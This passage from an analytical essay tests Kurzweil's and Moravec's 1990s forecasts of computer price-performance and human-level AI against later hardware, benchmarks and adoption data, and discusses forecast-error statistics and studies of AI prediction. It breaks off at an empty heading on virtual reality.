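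The book's chapter on 2019 gives the price as $4,000 in 1999 dollars, but the timeline at the back gives it as $1,000, as *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong*, an essay by a disappointed former admirer, points out. In an endnote, Kurzweil derives the $4,000 from $2,000 worth of neural-network chips, which in 1997 could do about 2 billion connection calculations a second. Doubling that 22 times gave him about 8 million billion for $2,000 in 2019, or 16 million billion for $4,000. By the same arithmetic, $1,000 would buy only 4 million billion, so the timeline's forecast is about five times what his calculation supports.

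Adjusted for inflation, $1,000 in 1999 was equivalent to about $1,500 in 2019 and $1,900 at the start of 2025. The chapter's $4,000 was equivalent to about $6,100 in 2019 and $7,600 at the start of 2025.

Kurzweil did not specify a numerical precision, so we also need to choose one. A chip can do more calculations a second if it stores each number in fewer bits, but the results are less accurate. Graphics normally uses 32-bit numbers, but neural networks often work well with 16 bits and sometimes with four. The table compares the forecast with the peak speeds that manufacturers list for two Nvidia graphics cards and Apple's M2 Ultra, which the essay uses as its generous case.

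| Hardware | Launch price | Precision | Trillion operations a second | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce RTX 2080 Ti (2018, still current in 2019) | $999 | 32-bit | 13.4 | 1,500-fold |
| The same card | $999 | 16-bit | 108 | 190-fold |
| Apple M2 Ultra (2023) | over $4,000, with computer | 32-bit | 27.2 | 740-fold |
| GeForce RTX 5090 (2025) | $1,999 | 32-bit | 105 | 190-fold |
| The same card | $1,999 | 16-bit | 419 | 48-fold |
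| The same card | $1,999 | 4-bit | 1,676 | 12-fold |

At the timeline's price, the forecast for 2019 was therefore about 1,500 times too high at ordinary precision. The chapter's larger budget would have bought three of the 2019 cards and a computer to put them in, which reduces the error to a factor of about 500. The essay's estimate for a cheap laptop understates Kurzweil's error. It lists a 2020 MacBook Air at 10.4 trillion operations a second, which is the speed of the later and more expensive M1 Max chip. The Air's M1 managed about 2.6 trillion, nearly 8,000 times slower than the forecast.

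Kurzweil's defenders can reasonably use low-precision figures. He was counting the simple, repetitive calculations of a neural network, and he expected chips specialised for them to be much cheaper per calculation than general-purpose processors. Manufacturers did build such circuits. With three RTX 5090 cards and four-bit numbers, the $4,000 version is only about four times too slow in 2025. However, manufacturers count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Each of Kurzweil's connection calculations arguably needs both, which would double every shortfall in the table.

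Two related forecasts did much better. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy about a trillion calculations a second in 2009, and in September of that year AMD released the Radeon HD 5870, a $379 graphics card with a peak of 2.7 trillion 32-bit calculations a second. He also expected supercomputers to reach 20 million billion calculations a second around 2010, and IBM's Sequoia did so in 2012, at the stricter 64-bit precision. However, a government can meet a supercomputer forecast by buying more processors, even if each one improves too slowly, whereas a price-performance forecast fixes the budget.

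### Turning a shortfall into years

A factor of 1,500 sounds like a hopeless miss, but exponential growth closes large gaps fairly quickly. If price-performance doubles every *D* years, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*) in *t* years. To close a shortfall of *S*, that factor has to equal *S*. Taking the base-2 logarithm of both sides and multiplying by *D* gives:

years late = *D* × log₂ *S*

The base-2 logarithm of the shortfall is the number of doublings still needed. A thousandfold shortfall requires almost exactly ten doublings, so if each takes two years, the predicted hardware will arrive about twenty years late.

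Closing the 1,500-fold shortfall would take about 10.6 doublings. The computer would arrive around 2030 at Kurzweil's assumed pace of one doubling a year, around 2040 if each doubling takes two years, and around 2051 if each takes three. The result is therefore another extrapolation rather than a measurement of how late the forecast is, and it depends heavily on the doubling time.

The doubling time estimated from actual products is also uncertain. Between the RTX 2080 Ti and the RTX 5090, 32-bit price-performance rose about fivefold after inflation, a doubling time of about two and three-quarter years. Starting from the 2009 Radeon, which was unusually good value, gives about four and a half years instead. Given the 190-fold shortfall in 2025, the $1,000 computer would arrive around 2046 at the faster rate and around 2059 at the slower one. Even the earlier date would mean a stretch factor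 of about 2.3, because the computer would take 47 years rather than the 20 Kurzweil allowed.

The date looks closer at four-bit precision, because fewer than four doublings would close the 12-fold gap. But chip designers can get the gain from switching from 32 bits to four only once, and they can then halve the number of bits only twice more before reaching a single bit.

Kurzweil argued that his estimate of the brain's speed hardly mattered, because a much higher or lower figure would move the date by relatively few years. This is true if computers improve as fast as he assumed. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* halves the estimate to 10¹⁶ calculations a second and still gives about 2023 as the year when $1,000 would buy that speed. His formula gives the same year for both estimates. The appendix also estimates that a detailed simulation of every neuron would need 10¹⁹ calculations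 a second, a thousand times more. That adds ten years if speed doubles every year, or thirty if it doubles every three years.

### Why the doubling slowed

Kurzweil got his yearly doubling by combining two trends. Every two years, chipmakers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip, and each transistor could switch about twice as fast. Together these quadrupled computing power every two years, or doubled it every year.

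Engineers could make transistors faster without overheating the chip because they lowered the voltage as they shrank the transistors. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described this method in 1974. The power that a transistor uses is proportional to *C* × *V*² × *f*, where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), *V* is the voltage and *f* is how often it switches. Halving all the dimensions and the voltage halves *C*, cuts *V*² to a quarter and allows *f* to double, so each transistor uses a quarter of the power. A chip of the same size can then hold four times as many transistors and run twice as fast while giving off the same amount of heat.

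In the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage much without transistors leaking too much current when switched off. If a transistor's dimensions halve and its speed doubles but the voltage stays the same, it uses as much power as before. Four times as many transistors fit in the same area of chip, so that area produces four times the heat. Manufacturers therefore held clock speeds down. Intel sold a 3.8-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004 and cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz version. In 2019, Apple's iMac Pro had a base speed of 3.2 gigahertz.

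That left only the growing number of transistors, which designers used to run many calculations in parallel. Over twenty years, losing the speed trend completely would reduce a millionfold improvement to a thousandfold one. That thousandfold difference is close to the shortfall at 32-bit precision, but partly by coincidence, since clock speeds kept rising for several years after 1999 and the growth in transistor numbers later slowed as well. The RTX 2080 Ti's main chip has 18.6 billion transistors, and the RTX 5090's, which is almost the same size, has 92.2 billion. The count doubled about every 2.7 years, nearly the same rate as price-performance between the two cards.

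Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide, but he didn't expect progress to slow. He thought chips would become three-dimensional, perhaps with carbon nanotube circuits, and he predicted in his 1999 book that nanotube lattices would be a prevalent form of computing circuitry by 2019. In August 2019, *Modern microprocessor built from complementary carbon nanotube transistors* (Hills et al., 2019) reported a working nanotube processor with about 14,000 transistors, fewer than one for every million in Nvidia's silicon chip. Three-dimensional construction had succeeded in memory by then, with manufacturers stacking flash storage in dozens of layers, but processors remained mostly flat.

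### Curve fitting and the next technology

Dan Luu thinks Kurzweil's error started with his curve. According to Luu, Kurzweil plotted points from the silicon era together with one much older point, then fitted what looks like a cubic. The old point pulls the curve down in the past, so it has to bend upwards in the future, and Kurzweil then overstated this as exponential growth in the growth rate.

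This complaint doesn't describe the 2001 computing chart very well, because the chart has 49 machines from across the century and its published formula is not a cubic. Luu's other complaint, that Kurzweil studied the curve's shape and not the mechanism behind it, applies more widely. Luu followed the semiconductor industry's roadmaps at the time and recalls companies racing to beat their targets, which briefly made progress look faster than exponential. Engineers expected this acceleration to be temporary. They also expected that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, a problem Luu says even undergraduate courses covered.

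Kurzweil himself acknowledged in his 1999 book that the apparent acceleration might come from adding the separate trends in transistor speed and density, and he used plain yearly doubling as the more conservative assumption. In 2001, he nevertheless included the acceleration in his formula.

We can test that formula against the same graphics cards. For 2019 it gives about 550 trillion calculations a second for $1,000, far below the figure in the book's timeline but still about 40 times what the RTX 2080 Ti could do at 32 bits. For 2025 it gives about 50,000 trillion, nearly 500 times the speed of the RTX 5090. The formula's error therefore grew more than tenfold in six years. If the forecast had only been off by a fixed number of years, and the growth rate had been roughly constant, the proportional error would have stayed about the same.

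Kurzweil argues that critics who say exponential growth must end are looking at one technology at a time. He accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then rapid growth, then a plateau. Rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they run out of food, but he thinks innovation has no comparable limit in this century, because each generation of tools helps create the next. Transistors took over when vacuum tubes reached their limits, and he expected another technology to take over from flat silicon chips in the same way.

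This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the end of Moore's law would end all progress in computing, but it is a weak basis for predicting when the next technology will arrive. The chart contains only four changes of technology, and although a successor arrived each time, that doesn't tell us how soon another will. A fifteen-year gap between technologies would take up a fairly small part of a chart covering about a century, but it would make a twenty-year forecast badly wrong.

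Kurzweil was still making the argument in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009). He said that a given sum bought a billion times more computation than when he was a student at MIT about forty years earlier, and that the next billionfold increase would take 25 years. A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings, so the doubling time would have to fall from around 16 months to ten. At that pace, price-performance would have risen more than 500,000-fold by early 2025. From the Radeon to the RTX 5090, it rose about elevenfold when both cards use 32-bit numbers, or about 170-fold if the newer card uses four-bit numbers.

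### How uncertainty grows with the horizon

Extrapolation can still be useful. Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested it on cost and production data for 62 technologies. They repeatedly picked a past date, fitted several proposed laws to the data available by then, and compared the predictions with later costs. The best performer was Wright's law, in which a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage every time total production doubles. A general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, did almost as well.

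Nagy and colleagues measured forecast errors as differences between the logarithms of actual and predicted costs. They found that the square root of this error typically grew by about 0.025 for each year added to the forecast horizon, so the error itself grew more than proportionally with the horizon.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide the range around a forecast should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift, so that each year brings the usual improvement plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. In the simplest version of their model, the variance of the forecast error is:

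variance = *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

Here *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, *τ* is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of years of past data. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from estimating the trend, because a small mistake in its slope produces a larger error every year. When Farmer and Lafond ran the same kind of test on 53 technologies, the errors fitted this approach well once they allowed for correlation between shocks in neighbouring years, which widens the range further. They had kept only technologies with clear improvement, so their results are weaker evidence about whether a new technology will start improving at all.

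Consider a forecaster with twenty years of data and a *K* of 0.25, meaning yearly shocks of roughly 25 percent. The simple formula gives a 95 percent range that extends by a factor of about 3.4 in either direction after five years, 7 after ten and 22 after twenty. With only ten years of data, about as long as Kurzweil's yearly doubling had lasted, the twenty-year factor rises to about 45.

A forecast with that range would have shown the uncertainty better than a single figure for 2019, but a 1,500-fold shortfall would still have fallen far outside it. Random variation around a stable trend is therefore a poor explanation for Kurzweil's miss. The trend changed when voltages stopped falling, which no forecaster could have predicted from past prices and speeds alone.

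The range converts to years by the same formula as a shortfall. A factor of 45 is about five and a half doublings, so at Kurzweil's pace his date of 2019 should have had a margin of five or six years on each side. With a doubling time of three years, the margin would be more than sixteen years.

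## From faster hardware to machine intelligence

In the 1990s, several forecasters used the hardware trend to predict when machines would be as intelligent as people. Their reasoning, the brain-equivalence argument, has three premises. The first is that we can estimate how many operations per second the brain performs. The second is that the hardware trend shows what year affordable computers will reach that number. The third is that software able to use this hardware as well as the brain uses its own will follow soon after. The forecasters discussed the numbers in great detail, but the argument was most likely to fail on the premise about software.

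### Counting the brain's operations

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain. He started with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

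Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against chess. Deep Blue's special chips did work that would have taken a general-purpose computer about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, or a thirtieth of that estimate. The machine and Garry Kasparov played at nearly the same level, so the estimate is right if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec found that plausible, but nobody had measured it. If the share was one part in 3,000, the same reasoning would give an estimate a hundred times higher.

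Moravec thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, and he expected home computers to reach the required speed before 2030. That speed was his third estimate of the brain's computing power. He recalled getting 10¹² operations a second in 1974 by counting switching events, then 10¹³ in the 1980s by scaling up an estimate for the retina by number of neurons, and finally 10¹⁴ by scaling it up by volume. The lower estimates had allowed earlier dates, and his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* suggested that human equivalence might arrive "perhaps by the next decade".

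Kurzweil counted connections between neurons instead, and his figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ is 200 times Moravec's. The difference is fewer than eight doublings, so it delays the date by about eight years if computers double in speed every year, or 23 if they take three years. Other experts disagreed by much more. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at which most participants accepted Moravec's view that hardware parity was ten to forty years away. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another thought single neurons might do far more than people assumed, which could leave computers ten billion times too slow. The two minorities' estimates differed by a factor of ten million, or about 23 doublings.

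### Where the software would come from

These writers all thought that machine intelligence would take more than fast hardware. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil called the software of intelligence "equally important" and suggested two ways to get it. Engineers could scan a brain and copy its circuits, or train very large neural networks, programs that adjust millions of numerical connections in response to examples. He expected that by the 2010s computers could read and understand documents on their own, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature.

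Moravec thought the history of AI showed that software kept pace with hardware. Computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers kept buying cheaper machines and sharing them among more people, so a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second. He put that at roughly the level of an insect, so he thought thirty years of disappointing results were to be expected. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed; he thought existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs.

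Vinge was more cautious than Moravec about software. He expected "lots of false starts and experimentation", and therefore thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. He still expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) similarly compared estimates of the brain's processing power with hardware trends, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

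Critics mostly attacked the software premise. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes an article by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that human-level AI would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. Allen thought science was nowhere near the necessary understanding and that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045.

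### Dates that have come due

Several forecasts of particular abilities can now be checked. For those still unfulfilled at the end of 2026, the table gives the minimum stretch factor, calculated to that date.

| Forecast | Made | Due | What happened | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer beats the world chess champion (Kurzweil) | 1990 | 1998 | Deep Blue won in 1997 | 0.9 |
| Translating telephones in common use (Kurzweil) | 1999 | 2009 | First phone apps in 2009; call translation built into a leading smartphone in 2024 | 1.0 or 2.5 |
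| People create most text by dictation (Kurzweil) | 1999 | 2009 | Software matched professional transcribers in a 2016 test; most people still type | 1.7 for the ability, over 2.7 for its use |
| Robots do simple household chores (Moravec) | 1999 | 2010 | Robot vacuum cleaners are common, general-purpose robots are not | over 2.4 |
| Computer fools 30 percent of questioners after five minutes (Alan Turing) | 1950 | 2000 | Clear success in a 2025 study | 1.5 |
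| Computer passes the Turing test (Kurzweil) | 1999 | 2029 | Five-minute version passed in 2025, longer version undecided | 0.9 for the short version |

Kurzweil's chess forecast had an advantage over the others because chess programs have ratings. In Moravec's data, the best program's rating rose from about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, or about 46 points a year. A forecaster could extend that trend to the champion's rating without estimating anything about brains. The number of move sequences that programs examined grew ten-million-fold over the same period, or about 23 doublings, so the rating rose roughly 80 points per doubling. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had no such record in 1957, when he predicted that a computer would win the championship within ten years. It took forty years, a stretch factor of 4.

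Whether the forecast of translating telephones succeeded depends on what counts as one. Kurzweil had a prototype in 2008, and by his own account no such product was on sale in June 2009, but several translation apps appeared by the end of that year. The early apps covered few languages, and two people typically shared one phone. In January 2024, Samsung built live translation of ordinary calls into its Galaxy S24, which is much closer to what a reader in 1999 would have imagined.

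Speech recognition shows a similar gap between ability and use. In 2016 Microsoft researchers reported a word error rate of 5.9 percent on recorded phone conversations, the same as that of professional transcribers. Kurzweil had claimed in 1999 that the best systems were already about as accurate as a human typist. He overestimated the technology of his day and wrongly assumed that people would stop typing once dictation worked.

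In *Scientific American* in 1999, Moravec predicted that by 2010 robots as big as people, with abilities similar to a lizard's, would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Separate robots now do some of these jobs. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household humanoid that remote human operators could guide through chores it had not learned.

Turing's own forecast came true twenty-five years late. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at once for five minutes, then picked which one they thought was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a young, introverted character, participants picked it over the human 73 percent of the time. Without those instructions, the figure was 36 percent. Participants picked ELIZA, a 1960s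 chatbot that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, 23 percent of the time, so Turing's threshold of 30 percent was not very demanding.

That result doesn't settle Kurzweil's forecast, because the rules of his bet with Mitch Kapor give each judge two hours with each candidate, long enough to probe a weakness that small talk would hide. Kurzweil had also predicted that in 2019 computers would be widely reported to pass the test, but that knowledgeable observers would not accept those reports. That describes 2025 well, so the prediction has a stretch factor of 1.3.

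### Parity without intelligence

Kurzweil's brain-speed computer missed its date badly, but Moravec's hardware forecast, which had a lower target, came true early by the standard he applied to Deep Blue. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed 10¹⁴ calculations a second in 2005. By 2018 a $999 graphics card could do slightly more than that with 16-bit numbers, and in 2025 a card costing about $1,000 in 1998 money did so with 32-bit numbers. A graphics card needs a computer around it and performs simple arithmetic in parallel, not the general-purpose instructions that Moravec counted, but he had measured Deep Blue's specialised chips just as generously.

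The machines that reached his figure did not become intelligent. For well over a decade after 2005, no supercomputer could hold a sensible conversation or reliably load a dishwasher. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which machines gain human abilities within a few years of matching the brain's computing power.

It is weaker evidence about the brain itself. A defender can answer that the estimate was too low, as Moravec had already decided twice about his own. But a defender who can raise the estimate after every disappointment can't offer a firm date, and so needs independent evidence of what a given amount of computation can do. In the 1990s there was such evidence for chess and a few vision tasks. Moravec had results up to about 10¹⁰ instructions a second, a ten-thousandth of his target, and reaching even that level at the time meant running programs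 far slower than a robot would need.

### What large networks did with the computation

The software premise looks much better from 2012 onwards. That year a neural network trained on two gaming graphics cards won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and developers began making networks larger. According to estimates by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI used about 40 million times as much computation to train GPT-4, released in 2023, as the 2012 network required. That is about 25 doublings in eleven years, far more than better chips alone could have supplied. Companies also bought many more chips and ran them for longer.

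Moravec had expected AI to wait for cheap hardware, because he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to create one artificial human when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". In the same paper, he predicted that large computers "at the factory" would learn from huge sets of examples, and that manufacturers would copy the results into vast numbers of cheaper machines. This second prediction is very close to how companies now train and sell AI, and it explains why the first was wrong. When millions of customers can share one trained program, an enormous training bill can make sense, and the price of a single brain-sized computer is no longer the main constraint.

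In a 1998 exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether Moravec's argument implied that AI would advance much faster if a few researchers got supercomputers and all the others lost their jobs. Moravec argued in the same exchange that most human skill is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". The internet later supplied much of that knowledge as text.

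Kurzweil also forecast this well. Companies trained networks on a large part of the world's writing, and OpenAI's GPT-3 showed how much they could learn from it in 2020, about a year after the end of the decade he had named. His preferred alternative, scanning a brain and copying it, contributed almost nothing. Developers built systems from scratch that do many of the brain's jobs, without first gaining the scientific understanding of the brain that Allen discussed, and they still understand poorly how these systems work.

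Moravec's and Kurzweil's 1990s estimates of the brain's computing speed also give roughly the right scale for training AI models, though neither man used them this way. Over thirty years, or about a billion seconds, a brain would perform about 10²³ operations at Moravec's speed and 2 × 10²⁵ at Kurzweil's. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4. The match may be luck, since the two brain estimates differ by a factor of 200 and neither model could do everything a thirty-year-old can. Still, it suggests that brain comparisons were a better guide to the total computation needed for learning than to the date when a home computer would think.

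*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) separated "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, from "insight", which needs new ideas. Forecasts that derive AI from Moore's law treat it as pure grind, usually without showing that no insight is missing, and the paper identified this as their weak point. Its example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Armstrong and Sotala asked how anyone could estimate when somebody would solve it. AI proved it in November 2026. New ideas had helped, including the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. But much of the work between that design and the proof was grind, and that work produced a machine capable of insight.

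### Mathematics before housework

Moravec compared advancing computer performance to water slowly flooding a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic and rote memory were in the lowlands and had flooded first. Chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, which the water was just reaching in 1998. The peaks were locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, the abilities in which evolution had given people the most practice. He expected the water to cover them within another half century.

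He was right that proving theorems would be easier to automate than housework. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years. Thirty years later AI can prove one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, but people still can't readily buy a robot that tidies an unfamiliar kitchen as dependably as a person.

Moravec expected social interaction to be among the last human abilities that machines would match, but language models learned to chat convincingly before robots learned to do the laundry. He had planned to build intelligence from the bottom up, with robots passing through stages that parallel the evolution of the brain. Developers skipped most of those stages because people had already written down a huge amount of conversation and reasoning, while nobody had recorded hand movements on the same scale.

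The same split appears in Kurzweil's 1999 list of tasks that computers could not yet do: describe the objects on a crowded kitchen table, summarise a film, recognise humour, tell a dog from a cat and tie shoelaces. Current models can do the first four, though how well they recognise humour is debatable. Google DeepMind showed a two-armed robot tying shoelaces in 2024, but only after people had guided the arms through the movements thousands of times.

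### Is 2029 still extravagant?

Kurzweil has long given 2029 as the year when AI will "do everything that any human being can do", as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). In 2013 this looked absurd to many informed people. In an essay for Edge that year, the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling wrote of the Singularity that "all the symptoms are absent" and that machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s. He took some comfort from Kurzweil's new job at Google, because a commercial firm was unlikely to fund the end of the human era.

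As of December 2026, Kurzweil's date looks far less extravagant, at least for work with words and symbols. AI has produced a proof that generations of mathematicians had failed to find, and it can pass for a person in a short conversation. The claim looks much weaker for physical work, because "everything" includes plumbing and nursing, and the forecast timelines for household robots have already more than doubled. Kurzweil could easily be about right on intellectual work and a decade or more too early on physical work.

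The economist John Quiggin (2026) disagrees in *The Singularity has been postponed*, whose subtitle puts superhuman AI twenty years away, "like fusion power". Most of the October post repeats his 2005 review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Quiggin argued that people who spend their lives on computers mistake rapid progress there for rapid progress everywhere. As counterexamples, he noted that Americans were spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and that he had waited six weeks for the book to arrive from the United States, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a steamship. He found Kurzweil's claims about biotechnology and nanotechnology unconvincing and thought only the appeal to Moore's law was worth taking seriously.

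Quiggin suggested in *Singularity review repost* (John Q, 2012) that most problems may eventually resemble weather forecasting, where steady improvements in performance require exponential growth in computation. If so, cheaper computing would bring only modest progress.

Quiggin was right that large increases in computation bring only small gains. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a language model's prediction error falls in proportion to computation raised to the power of about −0.05, so ten times as much computation cuts the error by only about 11 percent. But his argument leaves out how much small gains could achieve. Chess programs had also needed exponential growth in computation for steady gains in rating, and they still beat the world champion. Companies increased their computation so quickly that modest improvements in predicting text added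 up to large improvements in what models could do.

Quiggin also asked how demand for computation responds to its price. If a 1 percent fall in price raises the quantity bought by more than 1 percent, computing takes a growing share of the economy, and its rapid progress could eventually dominate growth. If the quantity rises by less, computing becomes nearly free and the rest of the economy carries on as before. In November, Quiggin (2026) applied this to AI in *The singularity and the knife-edge*. He considered it slightly more plausible that AI would radically transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected. This is more qualified than "twenty years away", and it fits the uneven record in mathematics and housework quite well.

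*Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a more general objection from the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, who calls claims that AI will probably be smarter than people by 2030 "completely baseless" because nobody can specify the operations that would produce such a machine. Häggström, a researcher at the same institute, replies that this argument would also rule out forecasting almost any invention before somebody had made it. Kurzweil's forecast of machines that learn by reading supports the reply, since he made it eighteen years before the Transformer. But a forecaster who can't describe the missing steps also can't say how long they will take, so Hattiangadi's point is a good reason to give wide ranges of dates.

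Vinge's window has four years left. For his forecast to come true, machines must surpass human intelligence, not just match it in some fields. He also expected a runaway in which such machines quickly design better ones. Forecasters remain divided about the runaway. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) notes that the AI Futures Project now estimates it will start in 2027, while the writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that it is not imminent.

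### How people choose a date for AI

The 2012 study by Armstrong and Sotala is the best-known attempt to examine such dates as a group. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 predictions to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. The predicted dates were often fifty years apart.

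Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts. Among the experts, 34 percent placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 39 percent of the non-experts. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failures. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues repeated the claim about experts.

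The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Exactly 62 entries had the label "expert authority", which described how someone had arrived at a prediction. The label covered experts who relied on intuition and apparently also amateurs who relied on experts, but not experts who used a model. Kurzweil, Moravec and I. J. Good therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

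Armstrong then compared four groups of forecasters, sorted by occupation. "AGI" means people working specifically on artificial general intelligence, rather than AI researchers in general.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

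The groups now look quite different, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". People who think human-level AI is near have more reason to work on it, so the field may attract optimists instead of making people optimistic. The difference therefore doesn't show that AGI researchers know more.

After the correction, the predictions still disagree widely, and dates about two decades away are still popular. The resemblance to failed predictions was always weaker evidence, because it involved only fifteen cases and a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its author had chosen a fairly early date.

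The study's test of the "Maes-Garreau law" is also still valid, because it did not use the faulty label. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gave this name to the idea that forecasters predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of them, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after, about 17 percent would have fallen in that range.

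This counts against the idea that forecasters are especially drawn to dates in the last years of their lives. People may still like to expect AI within their lifetimes, but fear of death isn't needed to explain that, since anyone in middle age who names a date twenty years away will probably expect to live to see it. The law may seem convincing because the most famous forecasters fit it so well. Kurzweil and Moravec were both born in 1948 and chose dates that fall when they are about 81. Vinge, born in 1944, died in 2024, six years before the end of his forecast window.

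## From working technology to everyday use

By 2016 software could transcribe speech as accurately as professionals, but most people still type. Optimists in the 1980s and 1990s often assumed that people would adopt a product more or less automatically once it worked and its price had fallen. Some products spread that way, a few of them faster than forecasters expected. Others sold poorly for decades, or caught on only when an emergency forced people to try them.

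### Why people don't use things that work

Price discourages buyers, and so does the effort of switching. A company that moves to electronic records has to retrain its staff and decide what to do with its old files. Habit matters too, since somebody who types comfortably gains little from dictation, especially in a room full of colleagues.

Sometimes rules prevent adoption. Doctors could see patients by video long before 2020, but Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, paid for this mainly when a rural patient travelled to an approved clinic. The government suspended that restriction in March 2020. Medicare patients had about 840,000 remote visits in 2019 and 52.7 million in 2020. The pandemic also gave them a strong reason to stay at home, so the new rules explain only part of the increase.

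These obstacles reinforce one another. Elzen, Geels and colleagues (2002), in *Socio-Technical Scenarios as a tool for Transition Policy*, use the word "regime" for the technology, infrastructure, laws and habits of a sector such as transport. Because the parts depend on each other, changing one alone is hard, and most innovation improves the existing arrangement only slightly. A new technology usually has to survive in a niche first, among people who will put up with its faults.

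Meanwhile, the makers of the old product improve it. Elzen and colleagues call this the sailing ship effect, after the way sailing ships got better when steamships began to compete with them. Historians dispute how much of that improvement was a response to steam, but computing has a similar case. Kurzweil predicted that electronic memory would have fully replaced rotating disks by 2019. Flash memory did become far cheaper, but disk makers kept raising the capacity of their drives, so a disk could still store the same data for much less money. They sold about 316 million drives in 2019, roughly half as many as in 2010. By then phones and most laptops used flash, but data centres still bought disks.

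A forecaster who extends one product's price curve will miss changes in the price of the competing product. Elzen and colleagues criticised technology scenarios for treating each technology as independent and for assuming that all customers have the same fixed preferences. They considered this picture limited but not wrong, since price and performance do matter.

### The purpose of a shopping trip

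Frank Geels and Wim Smit of the University of Twente collected old forecasts of how computers and telecommunications would affect traffic and compared them with what had happened for *De invloed van de informatiemaatschappij op verkeer en vervoer* (1997), a report to the Dutch transport ministry. Their *Failed technology futures* (2000) sets out seven features of forecasts that point to pitfalls or neglected aspects.

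One problem Lyons, Farag and Haddad identify in *The Substitution of Communications for Travel?* is that forecasters took too narrow a view of why people do things. If people went to the shops only to obtain goods, an online shop would make the trip unnecessary, but they also go for the company, which a website doesn't provide. Forecasters also overlooked the new activities that telecommunications make possible, some of which create travel. Two people who meet online, for example, may later travel to see each other.

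Geels and Smit thought that early exaggeration comes partly from the way technologies develop. Expectations affect what people fund and work on. An engineer who promises to end commuting will probably find a sponsor more easily than one who promises modest improvements to conference calls, so broad promises tend to come before sober assessments. If this is right, better forecasting methods won't remove all the early optimism, because some of it helps to get the technology built.

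### Virtual reality

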